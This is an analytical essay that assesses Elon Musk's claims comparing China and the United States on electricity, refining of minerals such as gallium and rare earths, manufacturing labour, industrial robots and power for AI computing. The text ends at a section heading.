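Adjusting for prices roughly doubles China's GDP relative to America's. Doubling the manufacturing ratio too would raise it from 1.6 to a little over three. That is surely too large an adjustment, because prices in the two countries differ less for traded goods such as cars and machines than for haircuts and rent. The real ratio therefore lies between 1.6 and a little over three, and Musk's figure is near the top of that range.

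Measuring what factories could produce instead of what they did produce would hardly change this. Larger Chinese industrial firms used 74.4% of their capacity in 2025, and American manufacturers also used about three quarters of theirs.

#### Steel, aluminium, cement and services

Much of China's industrial electricity goes into basic materials, which use a lot of power for each dollar of value added. In 2025 China made 961 million tons of crude steel, 1.69 billion tons of cement and 45 million tons of new aluminium. The United States makes about 80 million tons of steel, under 90 million tons of cement and less than 0.7 million tons of new aluminium a year. China therefore makes about 12 times as much steel, 19 times as much cement and more than 60 times as much new aluminium.

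Aluminium is the extreme case because smelters use an electric current to separate the metal from its ore. A ton takes about 13.5 megawatt-hours, so China's smelters used around 600 TWh in 2025. That is 6% of the country's electricity and more than half of what all American industrial customers buy. Cars and robots contain aluminium, so this capacity is worth having, but a country can also import the metal.

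The industries in Musk's forecast use much less electricity. High-tech and equipment manufacturing, which includes cars, electronics and machinery, used 19% of China's industrial electricity in the first ten months of 2026. But equipment manufacturing alone produced 36.8% of the value added of larger industrial firms in 2025.

Electricity use is a proxy for output that can move in the wrong direction when an economy shifts towards advanced products. If China closed an aluminium smelter and opened several robot factories, for example, its electricity use could fall while the value of its output rose. Wang (2026), in *今年前10个月全社会用电量同比增长3.7%*, quotes Wu Liqiang of the China Electricity Council, who said that electricity use in energy-intensive manufacturing had fallen year on year for three months running by October. Electricity use in high-tech and equipment manufacturing rose 6.5% that month.

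Services explain most of the difference between the electricity ratio and the GDP ratio. In 2025 Chinese services produced 57.7% of GDP with 19% of the country's electricity, or about $5.70 of value added per kilowatt-hour, compared with $1.05 in industry and construction. Services make up nearly four fifths of the American economy, so it needs far less electricity per dollar of GDP. Musk said the "real economy", which often means physical production. If he meant that, GDP is the wrong comparison for his claim, though a moment earlier he had called electricity a proxy for "the economy".

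### The Li Keqiang index

People were using electricity to judge China's economy long before Musk's interview. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then Communist Party leader of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made". He said he looked at electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending instead. The remark became public when WikiLeaks released the ambassador's cable in 2010, and *The Economist* combined the three measures into a "Keqiang index".

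The economists John Fernald, Eric Hsu and Mark Spiegel later tested such indicators in *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2021). They compared them with other countries' reported exports to China, which Chinese officials couldn't influence and which should rise when the Chinese economy grows faster. They looked for the combination of Chinese statistics that best tracked those exports and settled on eight, including electricity, rail freight and retail sales. They found that Chinese statistics had broadly become more reliable over time, but that official GDP had been excessively smooth since 2013.

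In *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (2017), Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used satellite measurements of the brightness of China's lights at night to decide how much weight to give each of Li's three indicators. Their estimates of growth were not lower than the official ones, contrary to what many sceptics expected.

This research supports a narrower claim than Musk's. Electricity, combined with other indicators, helps show whether China is growing faster or slower than before. But using electricity to compare the size of two economies at a given time works only if both use similar amounts for each unit of economic output. That amount can change a lot even within one country. The United States generated about 4,000 TWh in both 2005 and 2020, while its economy grew by roughly a quarter.

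Electricity is also becoming a less reliable guide to growth in China. From 2021 to 2025, electricity consumption grew by 6.6% a year and GDP by 5.4%, according to Zhitongcaijing, partly because electricity is replacing other fuels. A driver who trades a petrol car for an electric one uses more electricity without producing more. In the first ten months of 2026, vehicle charging and battery-swapping services used 55.9% more electricity than a year earlier, and internet data services used 40.8% more. Together they accounted for about a quarter of the growth in China's total electricity consumption.

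### Does Musk overrate hardware?

Zvi responded to the electricity comparison by writing that Musk has "terminal hardware manufacturing brain". He didn't explain the objection, but GDP figures support it. The United States produces about one and a half times as much as China at market exchange rates, with about 40% as much electricity. Much of its output is software, finance, medicine and design, which can pay for imported hardware. Zvi also called flat electricity output "a policy choice" that America could reverse, though he blamed economics as well as regulation for the lack of new plants. The acceleration in 2026 is some evidence that he is right.

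The best reply on Musk's behalf is that he was asked about particular industries, and two of the three, electric vehicles and humanoid robots, make hardware. A country can't match a large output of electric cars with financial services. AI also depends on physical equipment. Fortune (2026) quotes Dana Guernsey, chief executive of the energy company Voltus, as saying that energy is "now often the gating thing to furthering the AI economy". She has a commercial interest in the point, since Voltus pays customers to cut their use at busy times to free up power for others, but people who build data centres commonly make the same complaint.

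The reply is reasonable for cars and robots, although gross output and value added are better evidence there than electricity. It is much weaker for AI. Internet data services used 89 TWh in China in the first ten months of 2026, about 1% of the country's consumption, while its aluminium smelters use several times as much. A data centre's access to power depends on spare supply and grid connections at its site, and a national total made up mostly of use by factories, homes and smelters is almost no guide to either.

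## Ore refining and control of materials

Musk was much closer to the truth about refining than about electricity. China's share of refining averages about 70% across the main industrial minerals, slightly more than he claimed, and it produces 99% of the world's gallium. By weight, however, it refines only about half of the world's metal. China's control is tightest over materials that the world uses in small quantities, and in 2025 it showed that restricting them could stop foreign factories. But these materials are among the cheapest to stockpile, and producing them elsewhere would cost little compared with the damage a cut-off could do.

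### Twice the rest of the world

If China refines twice as much as the rest of the world combined, it refines two of every three tons, or about 67%. A share of s means that China refines s ÷ (1 − s) times as much as everyone else combined.

The shares below for lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and rare earths are the International Energy Agency's latest, as given in *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The shares for copper, aluminum and gallium are calculated from the US Geological Survey's (USGS) 2025 output figures in *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), *Aluminum* (Merrill, 2026) and *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026).

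| Mineral | China's share of refining | Multiple of the rest of the world | At least twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% | about 100 | Yes |
| Battery-grade graphite | 94% | 16 | Yes |
| Rare earths for magnets | 84% | 5 | Yes |
| Cobalt | 76% | 3.2 | Yes |
| Lithium | 74% | 2.8 | Yes |
| Aluminium (smelting) | 61% | 1.6 | No |
| Copper | 48% | 0.9 | No |
| Nickel | 31% | 0.4 | No |

The simple average of these shares is 71%, or 2.4 times the rest of the world. In a wider sample, China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA tracks, with a similar average share of around 70%, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). Musk said "on average", so his claim holds if every mineral counts equally.

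Musk's claim fails if materials are weighted by tonnage. The world produced 74 million tons of new aluminium and 29 million tons of refined copper in 2025, but only about 900 tons of gallium. China's combined share of the aluminium and copper is 57%, and it makes a little over half of the world's steel, which outweighs everything in the table. But Musk's point was that almost any product has Chinese content, and the unweighted average measures that better, because lacking a few grams of one material can stop a carmaker's production just as lacking a ton of steel can.

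Nickel is the clearest exception, but only when counting refining inside China. Indonesia refines the most nickel, and Chinese companies control about 75% of its capacity, according to BOFIT. China refines 31% of the world's nickel and Indonesia must refine more, so Chinese companies probably control at least 31 + 0.75 × 31, or 54%, of the world's nickel refining. The Chinese government has less power over the nickel refined in Indonesia than over gallium produced in China, because Indonesia controls its own exports.

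### What gallium is for

Musk's 98% matches an official US figure. China produced up to 98% of the world's gallium in 2023, according to USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026). The share is now 99%. Both figures cover low-purity gallium, the form that producers extract first. Chipmakers need a purer grade, and a company in New York makes some from imported metal and scrap.

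Only a small share of gallium "goes into solar cells," as Musk put it. Schnebele found that integrated circuits (chips) account for 73% of American gallium use and optoelectronic devices, which include LEDs, lasers, light sensors and solar cells, for 26%. Gallium arsenide cells are useful on spacecraft, but ordinary panels use silicon. Musk could have made a stronger point by citing gallium chips, which go into high-performance computers, telecommunications equipment and weapons.

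China leads in gallium largely because of its aluminium industry. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains about 50 grams of gallium per ton, and refineries can recover some of it while they process the ore. No company would mine bauxite for the gallium alone. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987.

### From a California mine to a motor and back

Musk described American rare earths travelling to China and returning inside motor parts. The journey has five steps:

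1. Miners at Mountain Pass in California dig up the ore, crush it and concentrate the rare-earth minerals.
2. A refinery dissolves the concentrate and separates the elements. They are chemically so alike that the liquid has to pass through hundreds of tanks, each of which improves the separation slightly. The products are oxides, such as neodymium-praseodymium oxide.
3. Another plant turns the oxides into metal and alloys it with iron and boron.
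4. A magnet maker grinds the alloy to powder, presses it and bakes it. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnet strong when it gets hot.
5. A motor maker fits the magnets into a motor, which goes to a customer in America.

For years, Chinese companies did most of the work after the first step. But Musk's account of shipments to China was about ten months out of date when he gave it. MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, stopped selling concentrate to China in April 2025, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy*. China had just imposed 125% tariffs, and Funk (2025) reported in *America's only rare earths mine is hearing from lots of anxious companies* that the company said selling under them was "neither commercially rational nor aligned with America's national interests". In July 2025, the company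 agreed with the US government to end the shipments altogether.

American exports of rare-earth ores and compounds fell from 37,500 tons in 2024 to 14,000 tons in 2025, according to *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026). American output of refined compounds and metals rose from 120 tons in 2021 to 8,900 tons in 2025.

Musk was still right that America lacks refining capacity. MP Materials produced about 51,000 tons of rare earths in concentrate in 2025, while China Northern Rare Earth, the world's largest producer, made about 95,000 tons of oxides, according to S&P Global (2026). The American company therefore mines more than half as much as its Chinese competitor, but the entire United States refines less than a tenth as much. The country imports all the heavy rare earths it uses, including dysprosium and terbium.

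### Why refining moved to China

China's position comes from refining rather than mining. In 2025 it mined 1.8 million tons of copper and refined 14 million. Its main advantage is cost. According to the IEA, a refinery costs from 20% to more than 150% more to build outside the country that dominates the mineral, and about 50% more to run on average. Equipment and construction account for the higher building costs, while raw materials and energy account for most of the higher running costs.

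Pollution rules widened the gap for rare earths. The ores usually contain radioactive thorium, and separation uses large amounts of acid. Mountain Pass stopped separating rare earths in 1998 after its wastewater pipeline leaked repeatedly. Chinese producers faced looser rules and could sell for less. Pollution is a weaker explanation for some other minerals. Musk said Tesla's refinery has no toxic emissions.

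When refining moved to China, the expertise moved with it, so companies building refineries elsewhere have to find engineers and machines as well as ore. One method of making heat-resistant magnets, for example, spreads dysprosium or terbium along the boundaries between the metal's grains, so that the magnet needs less of it. Patents cover much of the method, and only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

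BOFIT credits decades of government-backed investment for China's position, and the IEA estimates that Chinese firms put about $120 billion into foreign mining between 2023 and 2025. The resulting capacity can drive competitors out of the market. Copper smelters normally earn a fee for processing a mine's concentrate, but Chinese expansion and scarce concentrate pushed the benchmark fee for 2026 to zero. Smelters outside China now run at less than 70% of capacity, compared with around 85% for Chinese smelters.

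### How a refining share becomes leverage

A large share of a material's supply gives a government leverage only if buyers can't quickly find another supplier, use a substitute or draw on stockpiles. China's 48% share of refined copper gives it little leverage because American buyers get most of their imports from Chile, and China itself depends on foreign copper mines.

Rare earths are different because small amounts are essential to very expensive products. The Chinese exports subject to export controls earned a little over $11 billion in 2025. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the rare-earth rules China announced that October would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of everything made with the materials, so it is an upper limit on the damage, not a forecast. Even so, withholding the materials costs China much less than it could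 cost its customers.

China uses licences to do this. An exporter must apply to the Ministry of Commerce, which can approve, delay or refuse a shipment.

| Target | Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium, to all countries | Licences required from August 2023 | In force |
| Gallium, to the United States | Export ban from December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027, except for military users |
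| Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | Licences required from April 2025 | In force |
| Five more rare earths, and foreign products made with Chinese rare earths | Controls announced in October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, and China extended each by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) connects the rare-earth extension to trade talks with Washington. On the gallium extension, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called it a sign of "continued goodwill". Two-month extensions are too short for foreign manufacturers to plan much around. According to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), China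 never suspended the April rules, which cover the elements that matter most for high-performance magnets. However, it has given some exporters general licences, so they don't have to apply for each shipment.

In June 2026 China also put ten American companies on its export control list, including the rare-earth companies MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. These companies are trying to replace Chinese supply and may need Chinese equipment to do it.

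The April 2025 rules forced some carmakers to cut or temporarily stop production. They also split the market, so that by April 2026 gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. This gives manufacturers a reason to move to China even when they can get a licence elsewhere.

Fortune's *Elon Musk says Tesla will have 'thousands' of Optimus robots* reported Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, along with the Chinese curbs, which also affected the magnets Tesla needs for Optimus. By December 2026, though, Musk expected useful robots at scale only in late 2027. A delay of two or three months over magnets would explain little of that slip. In February he told Patel and Collison that production would also start slowly because nearly every part of Optimus is a new design with no existing supply chain.

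### What happened when China banned gallium exports

The gallium ban is the best test of the strength of this leverage, because China had 99% of the market and cut off the United States for almost a year. American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kilograms, and American consumption hardly changed. The average import price rose from $439 to $580 a kilogram, which added about $3.5 million to the cost of 25,000 kilograms, a trivial amount for the American chip industry.

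Much of the gallium probably came from China through other countries, or from recycled scrap. Canada was the largest supplier to the United States from 2021 to 2024, although it produces no primary gallium. The ban may have done more harm further along the supply chain, since imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter.

The rare-earth rules did more damage, perhaps because buyers had less warning. China had tightened its gallium controls in stages since 2023, while the April 2025 rare-earth rules took effect immediately. Exporters also had to apply for licences to sell to any country, so buyers couldn't easily avoid the rules by buying through a third country.

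### Stockpiles and substitutes

Stockpiling would have softened both shocks at little cost. American gallium users held about 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks. A year's supply would cost about $11 million at 2025 import prices. The IEA estimates that the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would be less than $900 million a year for all countries other than the dominant supplier.

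Substitutes help less. Silicon can replace gallium arsenide in solar cells, but Schnebele notes that many military chips have no effective alternative. Light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several uses, but they generally perform worse. Carmakers can also use induction motors, which need no permanent magnets, as Tesla did in its early cars. Induction motors are harder to use in a robot's arm, where motors must be small and light.

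If rare-earth prices tripled, the cost of a car would rise by only 0.1%, according to the IEA. China therefore gains little leverage by raising prices and has to withhold supply instead. For the same reason, a carmaker could pay a non-Chinese refinery far more than the Chinese price without its customers noticing.

### New refineries in America and allied countries

Chinese competitors could still bankrupt such a refinery by selling for less, so the US government has guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium for ten years. The oxide's average price in 2025 was $69, and at that price taxpayers would pay the remaining $41 per kilogram.

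MP Materials expected to ship its first qualified magnets to General Motors in the last quarter of 2026 and to start commercial-scale production of two heavy rare earths, according to Griffin (2026) in *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon-Backed MP Materials to Start Rare Earths Plant in 2026* (2025) reported that the company's heavy rare-earth plant should produce about 200 tons of dysprosium and terbium a year. That is twice what the United States imported in 2025 as heavy rare-earth compounds and metals, which Johnston (2026) estimates at roughly 100 tons in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, although much more arrives inside finished goods. Mountain Pass ore contains little dysprosium or terbium, so the plant may need ore from other suppliers to reach 200 tons a year.

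China's share of rare-earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). If every planned project opens on time, the share will fall to 70% by 2035. Musk's "twice the rest of the world" would still hold for rare earths at that share. The G7 countries agreed in June 2026 that by 2030 no single outside country should control more than 60% of the supply.

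Magnet production outside China is further behind. By 2035, mines outside China could supply nearly 50,000 tons of magnet rare earths a year, but the IEA expects refineries there to handle less than 40,000 tons, and makers of metals, alloys and magnets only about 18,000. Without more magnet factories, American and Australian material could still go to China for the later steps.

Gallium should be easier to source outside China. Countries outside China, Japan and Russia have about 100,000 kilograms of unused annual capacity, more than five times what American manufacturers consume. Companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the US government is paying $29.9 million towards a demonstration plant in Louisiana.

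Tesla has built two of the new American plants itself. Musk said in February that it had finished its lithium refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, and begun refining. He also described a nickel refinery in Austin that supplies material for cathodes, the positive electrodes of batteries. He called them the largest lithium and nickel refineries outside China, but gave no output for either. The nickel claim is hard to believe, given how much Indonesia refines.

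Tesla built both plants without a robot workforce, and employment in the rare-earth industry doesn't support Musk's worry that America would run out of workers for more refineries. American rare-earth mines and mills employed an average of only 670 people in 2025, up from 293 in 2021, while output of refined compounds and metals grew more than seventyfold. Robots might lower construction costs, and China's lower construction costs are part of its advantage. But most of the obstacles the IEA lists involve costs, equipment, permits and specialist skills, and a large general workforce would solve few of them.

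## Workforce: population, hours and output per worker

China has about four times America's population, as Musk said, and almost ten times as many manufacturing workers. But the average American manufacturing worker produces about six times as much value, or about three times as much after the largest plausible adjustment for lower Chinese prices. Musk's suggestion that Chinese workers may be more productive is therefore wrong for manufacturing as a whole, though it may be right for some of the factories he knows.

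### Headcount, hours and output per hour

Musk's argument multiplies three numbers:

output = workers × hours per worker × output per hour.

Musk told Patel and Collison that China has four times as many people as America, that they each work more, and that they may also be more productive. He concluded that America "can't win on the human front".

The headcount is right. China had 1,405 million people at the end of 2025, with 851 million aged 16 to 59 and 725 million employed, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. The United States has about 342 million people, with just under 200 million in that age range and about 163 million employed. China's figures are 4.1 to 4.4 times the US figures on all three measures.

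The gap is much wider in manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, publishes the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, so dividing a country's robot count by that density gives its manufacturing workforce. At the end of 2024 the United States had 393,700 robots and a density of 307, which implies 12.8 million workers. China had 2,027,000 robots and a density of 166, which implies 122 million. The robot counts come from the IFR's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) and *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025).

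Work ethic is hard to measure, but hours are a rough guide. Chinese official surveys have put the average week in enterprises at about 49 hours in recent years, about 20% more than the roughly 40 hours worked in American factories. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figure covers services as well as manufacturing.

The table combines these figures with manufacturing value added in 2024, assuming 50 working weeks a year in both countries.

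| Manufacturing, 2024 | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 122 million | 12.8 million | 9.5 |
| Hours per worker per year | 2,450 | 2,000 | 1.2 |
| Value added per hour | $16 | $113 | 0.14 |
| Total value added | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 1.6 |

Musk's assumptions about workers, hours and output per hour imply that China's factory output is at least 4 × 1.2 × 1, or nearly five, times that of the United States. The actual ratio is 9.5 × 1.2 × 0.14, or 1.6. He understated China's advantage in factory workers and overlooked a roughly sevenfold American advantage in output per hour. Output per worker is about $38,500 in China and $227,000 in the United States.

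The number of Chinese manufacturing workers is the least certain figure here. In Robotics 24/7's *Global robot density hits 162 units, up 118% since 2016*, China has 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, far above the American 295. The International Federation of Robotics has since switched to updated Chinese labour data, and the older density implies a workforce less than a third as large as the newer data do. But even if China had only 37 million manufacturing workers, each would produce about $127,000, still well below the American figure.

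China's manufacturing value added has grown since then, reaching 34.7 trillion yuan in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Fourth Quarter and Full Year*. That is about $4.85 trillion at the year's average exchange rate.

### What market prices hide

Lower prices in China make its workers look less productive than they are. The largest plausible adjustment for these prices, discussed in the section on electricity, doubles China's manufacturing output relative to America's. An American worker would then produce about three times as much as a Chinese worker, rather than six times as much.

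Price competition can also lower measured productivity, even when workers produce just as much. Suppose a Chinese and an American car factory each employ 1,000 people and build 50,000 cars a year. A price war leaves the Chinese factory with $4,000 of value added per car, while tariffs help the American one keep $10,000. Value added per worker is then $200,000 in China and $500,000 in America, although the workers build the same number of cars. Musk runs car factories in both countries, so he may be thinking of cars per worker, and his impression could well be right by that measure.

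The averages also cover very different products. American factories make many medicines, aircraft and advanced machines, which earn a lot per worker, while China still employs millions of people making clothes, toys and furniture. The gap between the best factories in each country is probably much smaller than the gap between the averages.

The difference also appears in figures for the whole economy, so it probably isn't just a quirk of manufacturing statistics. Output per worker in China was 184,413 yuan in 2025, or about $25,800, compared with roughly $190,000 in America. Adjusted for price differences between the two countries, the American figure was about 3.4 times the Chinese one. Chinese output per worker grew by 6.1% that year. If it kept growing four percentage points faster than America's, the adjusted gap would close in about 30 years.

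### Suppliers and process knowledge

The best case for Musk's view is that value added does not measure much of what makes a manufacturing region productive. A company developing a new motor in a dense cluster can find nearby firms to cut a mould, wind a coil or plate a shaft within days, and can hire technicians who have done similar work. A part that needs ten redesigns takes ten weeks if each redesign takes a week, but almost a year if each one means waiting five weeks for a distant supplier.

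Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, made a similar point in 2017. He doubted that America's tooling engineers, who design the moulds and fixtures used in mass production, would fill a room, but said China's would fill several football fields. He was speaking in China, where Apple makes most of its products, so he had reasons to praise the country. But Apple still relies on Chinese suppliers despite years of political pressure to leave, which suggests that he meant it.

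People in manufacturing also gain knowledge that is hard to write down, such as which vibration means a cutting tool is about to fail. This process knowledge lowers costs as production grows. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. If robot motors followed the same rule, a country that had made eight times as many motors as its rival (three doublings) would need 51% (0.8³) as much labour per motor.

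Value added captures little of this, because when many firms have the same knowledge and compete hard, most of the savings go to their customers, as happened with solar panels. A cluster's ability to make something new also doesn't appear in the statistics until someone orders it.

But experience and population are different advantages. India has more people than China, yet its manufacturing value added is about a tenth of China's, and it installed almost 10,500 industrial robots in 2025, 3% of the Chinese figure. America's shortage of toolmakers and process engineers is a serious problem for Musk's plans, but having a quarter of China's population doesn't explain it. Musk's remedy, Optimus, is also poorly suited to this shortage, because he expects the robot to begin with "simple tasks" and toolmaking is complex.

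### Births and the future workforce

Musk mentioned America's low birth rate and said that deaths there would soon outnumber births. Both points are about right, but China is worse off on each.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Births, 2025 | 7.9 million | about 3.6 million |
| Deaths, 2025 | 11.3 million | about 3.1 million |
| Births per woman | 0.96 | just under 1.6 |
| Change in ages 15–64 by 2050 (UN projection) | down by about a quarter | roughly level |

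Chinese fertility was 1.1 births per woman in 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). Asia Society's *China 5* gives an estimate of 0.96 for 2025 and notes that the Year of the Dragon temporarily raised births in 2024. Replacement is about 2.1, so each generation is less than half the size of the one before at 0.96, and about three quarters at the American rate.

China has 4.1 times as many people as the United States but now only 2.2 times as many births. Its advantage in young workers will therefore roughly halve by the mid-2040s, even without immigration to America. Births in China have fallen abruptly since 2019, when there were 14.7 million, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 6/2026* (2026). In *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* (2026), the demographer Yi Fuxian points out that official projections from 2016 put births in 2025 at 14.33 million, almost twice the actual number.

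Projections of the workforce are much more reliable than projections of births, because everyone who will be of working age before 2041 has already been born. The UN's figures imply that China's lead in people aged 15 to 64 will shrink from more than four to one now to a little over three to one in 2050.

China's working-age population is shrinking too slowly to matter much for Musk's forecast. The number of people aged 16 to 59 fell by 6.6 million, or 0.8%, in 2025. Even if the annual loss doubled immediately, that number would be about 8% lower after five years. China is also gradually raising its retirement ages, which will keep some older people at work.

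### Zvi's objections

Zvi made three objections to Musk's claims about labour: Chinese fertility is low, China has "massive youth unemployment", and many foreigners would gladly come to America to take the jobs Musk can't fill. He gave no figures. The figures above support his point about fertility, but only over decades.

He is also right about youth unemployment. China's official rate for people aged 16 to 24 who aren't students reached 18.9% in August 2025. But it's an odd objection to the claim that China has plenty of workers, since China could still employ these people. It does show that a large population doesn't automatically produce more, because companies hire only when they can sell the output. Many of the unemployed are also graduates who don't want factory work, so China can have unemployed young people and short-staffed factories at the same time.

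Immigration is the strongest of the three objections. The United States can attract workers on a scale that China can't, and BOFIT calls the effect of migration on China's population negligible. The United States doesn't need to match China's workforce, which it could never do through immigration. A million more factory workers would enlarge its manufacturing workforce by about 8%, and a few thousand experienced technicians could make a large difference to a new industry.

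The obstacle is political. Net immigration to the United States fell by roughly half in the year to mid-2025, to about 1.3 million. In September 2025 immigration officers detained about 475 people at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. More than 300 were South Koreans, many of them there to install equipment, which takes the kind of process knowledge America lacks.

Zvi also wrote that he didn't understand Musk's talk of running out of humans. Musk's reasoning was that people who do one job can't do another, which is true, but the number of factory workers can still change. If one in every hundred employed Americans moved into manufacturing, its workforce would grow by about 13%. Employers would have to pay enough to attract them, and other industries would lose them. Musk's remark that very few Americans are "pining to refine" is therefore partly about wages. A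 humanoid that cost less than those wages would help, but so would higher prices for American metal or cheaper conventional automation.

### Conventional factory robots

China is already using robots to make up for its shrinking workforce. Most industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint or move parts, usually from a fixed position. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total and 20% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). American factories installed almost 38,500, up 12%.

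| Industrial robots | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 |
| In use, end of 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 | 5.1 |
| Per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2025 | 193 | 323 | 0.6 |

The robot densities come from Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026), which ranks the United States eighth in the world and China nineteenth. South Korea leads with a density of 1,066. The United States therefore still has more robots per worker than China, which is one reason American workers produce more.

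China is catching up with the United States in robot density. Its density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 24% for North America. China would pass the United States in about five years if both countries repeated their 2025 percentage growth each year, or in about 12 years if each kept adding the same number of robots per 10,000 workers as it did in 2025. Both countries now install about 30 robots a year for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, but China's density rises faster because American factories need more of theirs to replace old machines.

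These installations are large enough to offset much of the demographic decline in manufacturing. The sector employs about 17% of China's workers and would lose about 1.1 million a year if its workforce shrank in proportion to the working-age population. To make up for that, each robot installed in 2025 would have to do the work of about three people. This is plausible for a machine that runs day and night, although some of the new robots only replace old ones. Conventional robots do little in farming, construction and services, so they wouldn't help with the much larger losses there.

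The federation expects Chinese installations to grow by an average of 5% to 10% a year through 2029, partly because of labour shortages, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Electronics factories installed the most robots in 2025 (96,400), followed by carmakers (78,900). Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the total, a slightly smaller share than in 2024, because foreign suppliers' sales grew faster.

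Musk said America "might have a shot at the robot front", but China is well ahead in both installing and producing conventional robots. American factories buy most of their robot arms from Japanese and European companies, so the United States would start with less experience making robots than China and fewer people to make them.

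## AI: electricity, chips and models

China has more than enough electricity for AI but only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, because American export controls keep it from buying the best chips and the machines that make them. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, and its share was still rising in 2026 despite the power shortage Musk had warned about. Chinese developers' models are still only months behind the best American ones, and China leads in models that anyone can download.

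### How electricity becomes AI

AI chips use electricity to do the calculations needed to train and serve models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well, then serve it by running it for users. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together, so it needs a great deal of power in one place. Companies can serve a model from many smaller sites.

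Chips and power are useless without each other. Suppose a country has N chips, its data centres can draw P kilowatts, and each chip needs w kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Then

chips running = the smaller of N and P ÷ w.

Musk told Patel and Collison that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need roughly a gigawatt of generating capacity, or about 3 kilowatts each. At that rate, a company with 500,000 chips and one gigawatt would have to leave 170,000 chips idle. He expected American companies to reach this position. He sees China as roughly like a company with three gigawatts but only 100,000 chips, which would use a tenth of its power.

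Musk counted the power used by networking, storage and ordinary processors as well as the chip, then added 40% for cooling on the hottest day of the year and another 20% to 25% so that some generators could be offline for servicing. Epoch AI, a research group, simply multiplies a chip's maximum power by 2.5. A GB300 draws up to about 1.4 kilowatts, so Epoch's method gives 3.5 kilowatts per chip, or about 290,000 chips per gigawatt. Musk's estimate is therefore reasonable, and if anything slightly understates the power needed.

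### Musk's case that America will run short of power

A data centre needs an agreement with the local utility to draw a lot of electricity from the grid, and Musk complained that the utility studies the request for a year before replying. New power plants wait longer to connect. The median wait in the United States rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to the magazine Works in Progress. The magazine blames a backlog of studies and a first-come, first-served queue, and says energy itself is not scarce.

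Companies can avoid the queue by generating power on site. xAI did this for Colossus 2, its data centre in Memphis, but Musk said permit problems in Tennessee forced it to build the power plant across the border in Mississippi and run power lines for several miles. He also said gas turbines were sold out through 2030. The scarcest parts are the blades and vanes, which are cast by only three companies and arrive 12 to 18 months after everything else. Solar panels don't need turbines, but he listed tariffs, land and permits as obstacles to using them.

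The turbine shortage has mattered less than he suggested. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, writes that getting around the limits at the big turbine makers "proved far easier than many had feared". Data centres have bought fuel cells from Bloom Energy and piston engines from Bergen Engines and Wärtsilä, none of which need turbine blades. But SemiAnalysis agrees with Musk about the grid, which it says can't add capacity fast enough for the largest AI companies.

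### Patel's objection about cost

Patel pointed out that energy is only 10% to 15% of the total cost of owning a data centre. He was questioning the plan to put data centres in orbit, but the point also applies on the ground. Musk replied that the problem is the availability of energy, not its price.

Energy is easier to obtain when it is a small share of a data centre's costs, because the company can pay more for it. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million a year, including $12.5 million for energy. If on-site power costs twice as much as grid power, using it raises the total by only 12.5%. If the chips sit idle for lack of power, the company wastes most of the other $87.5 million. It should therefore be willing to pay two or three times the usual price for electricity that arrives sooner, and to buy equipment that would be too expensive for an ordinary utility.

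Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises a December 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and colleagues, who concluded that power is less of a bottleneck for American AI than most people think. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* assumes instead that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing power. It concentrates on how fast a new data centre can get power, and money helps less with that. A company can buy more expensive generators, but it can't always pay for a faster permit or persuade a town that doesn't want a data centre.

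### Did chips pile up in 2026?

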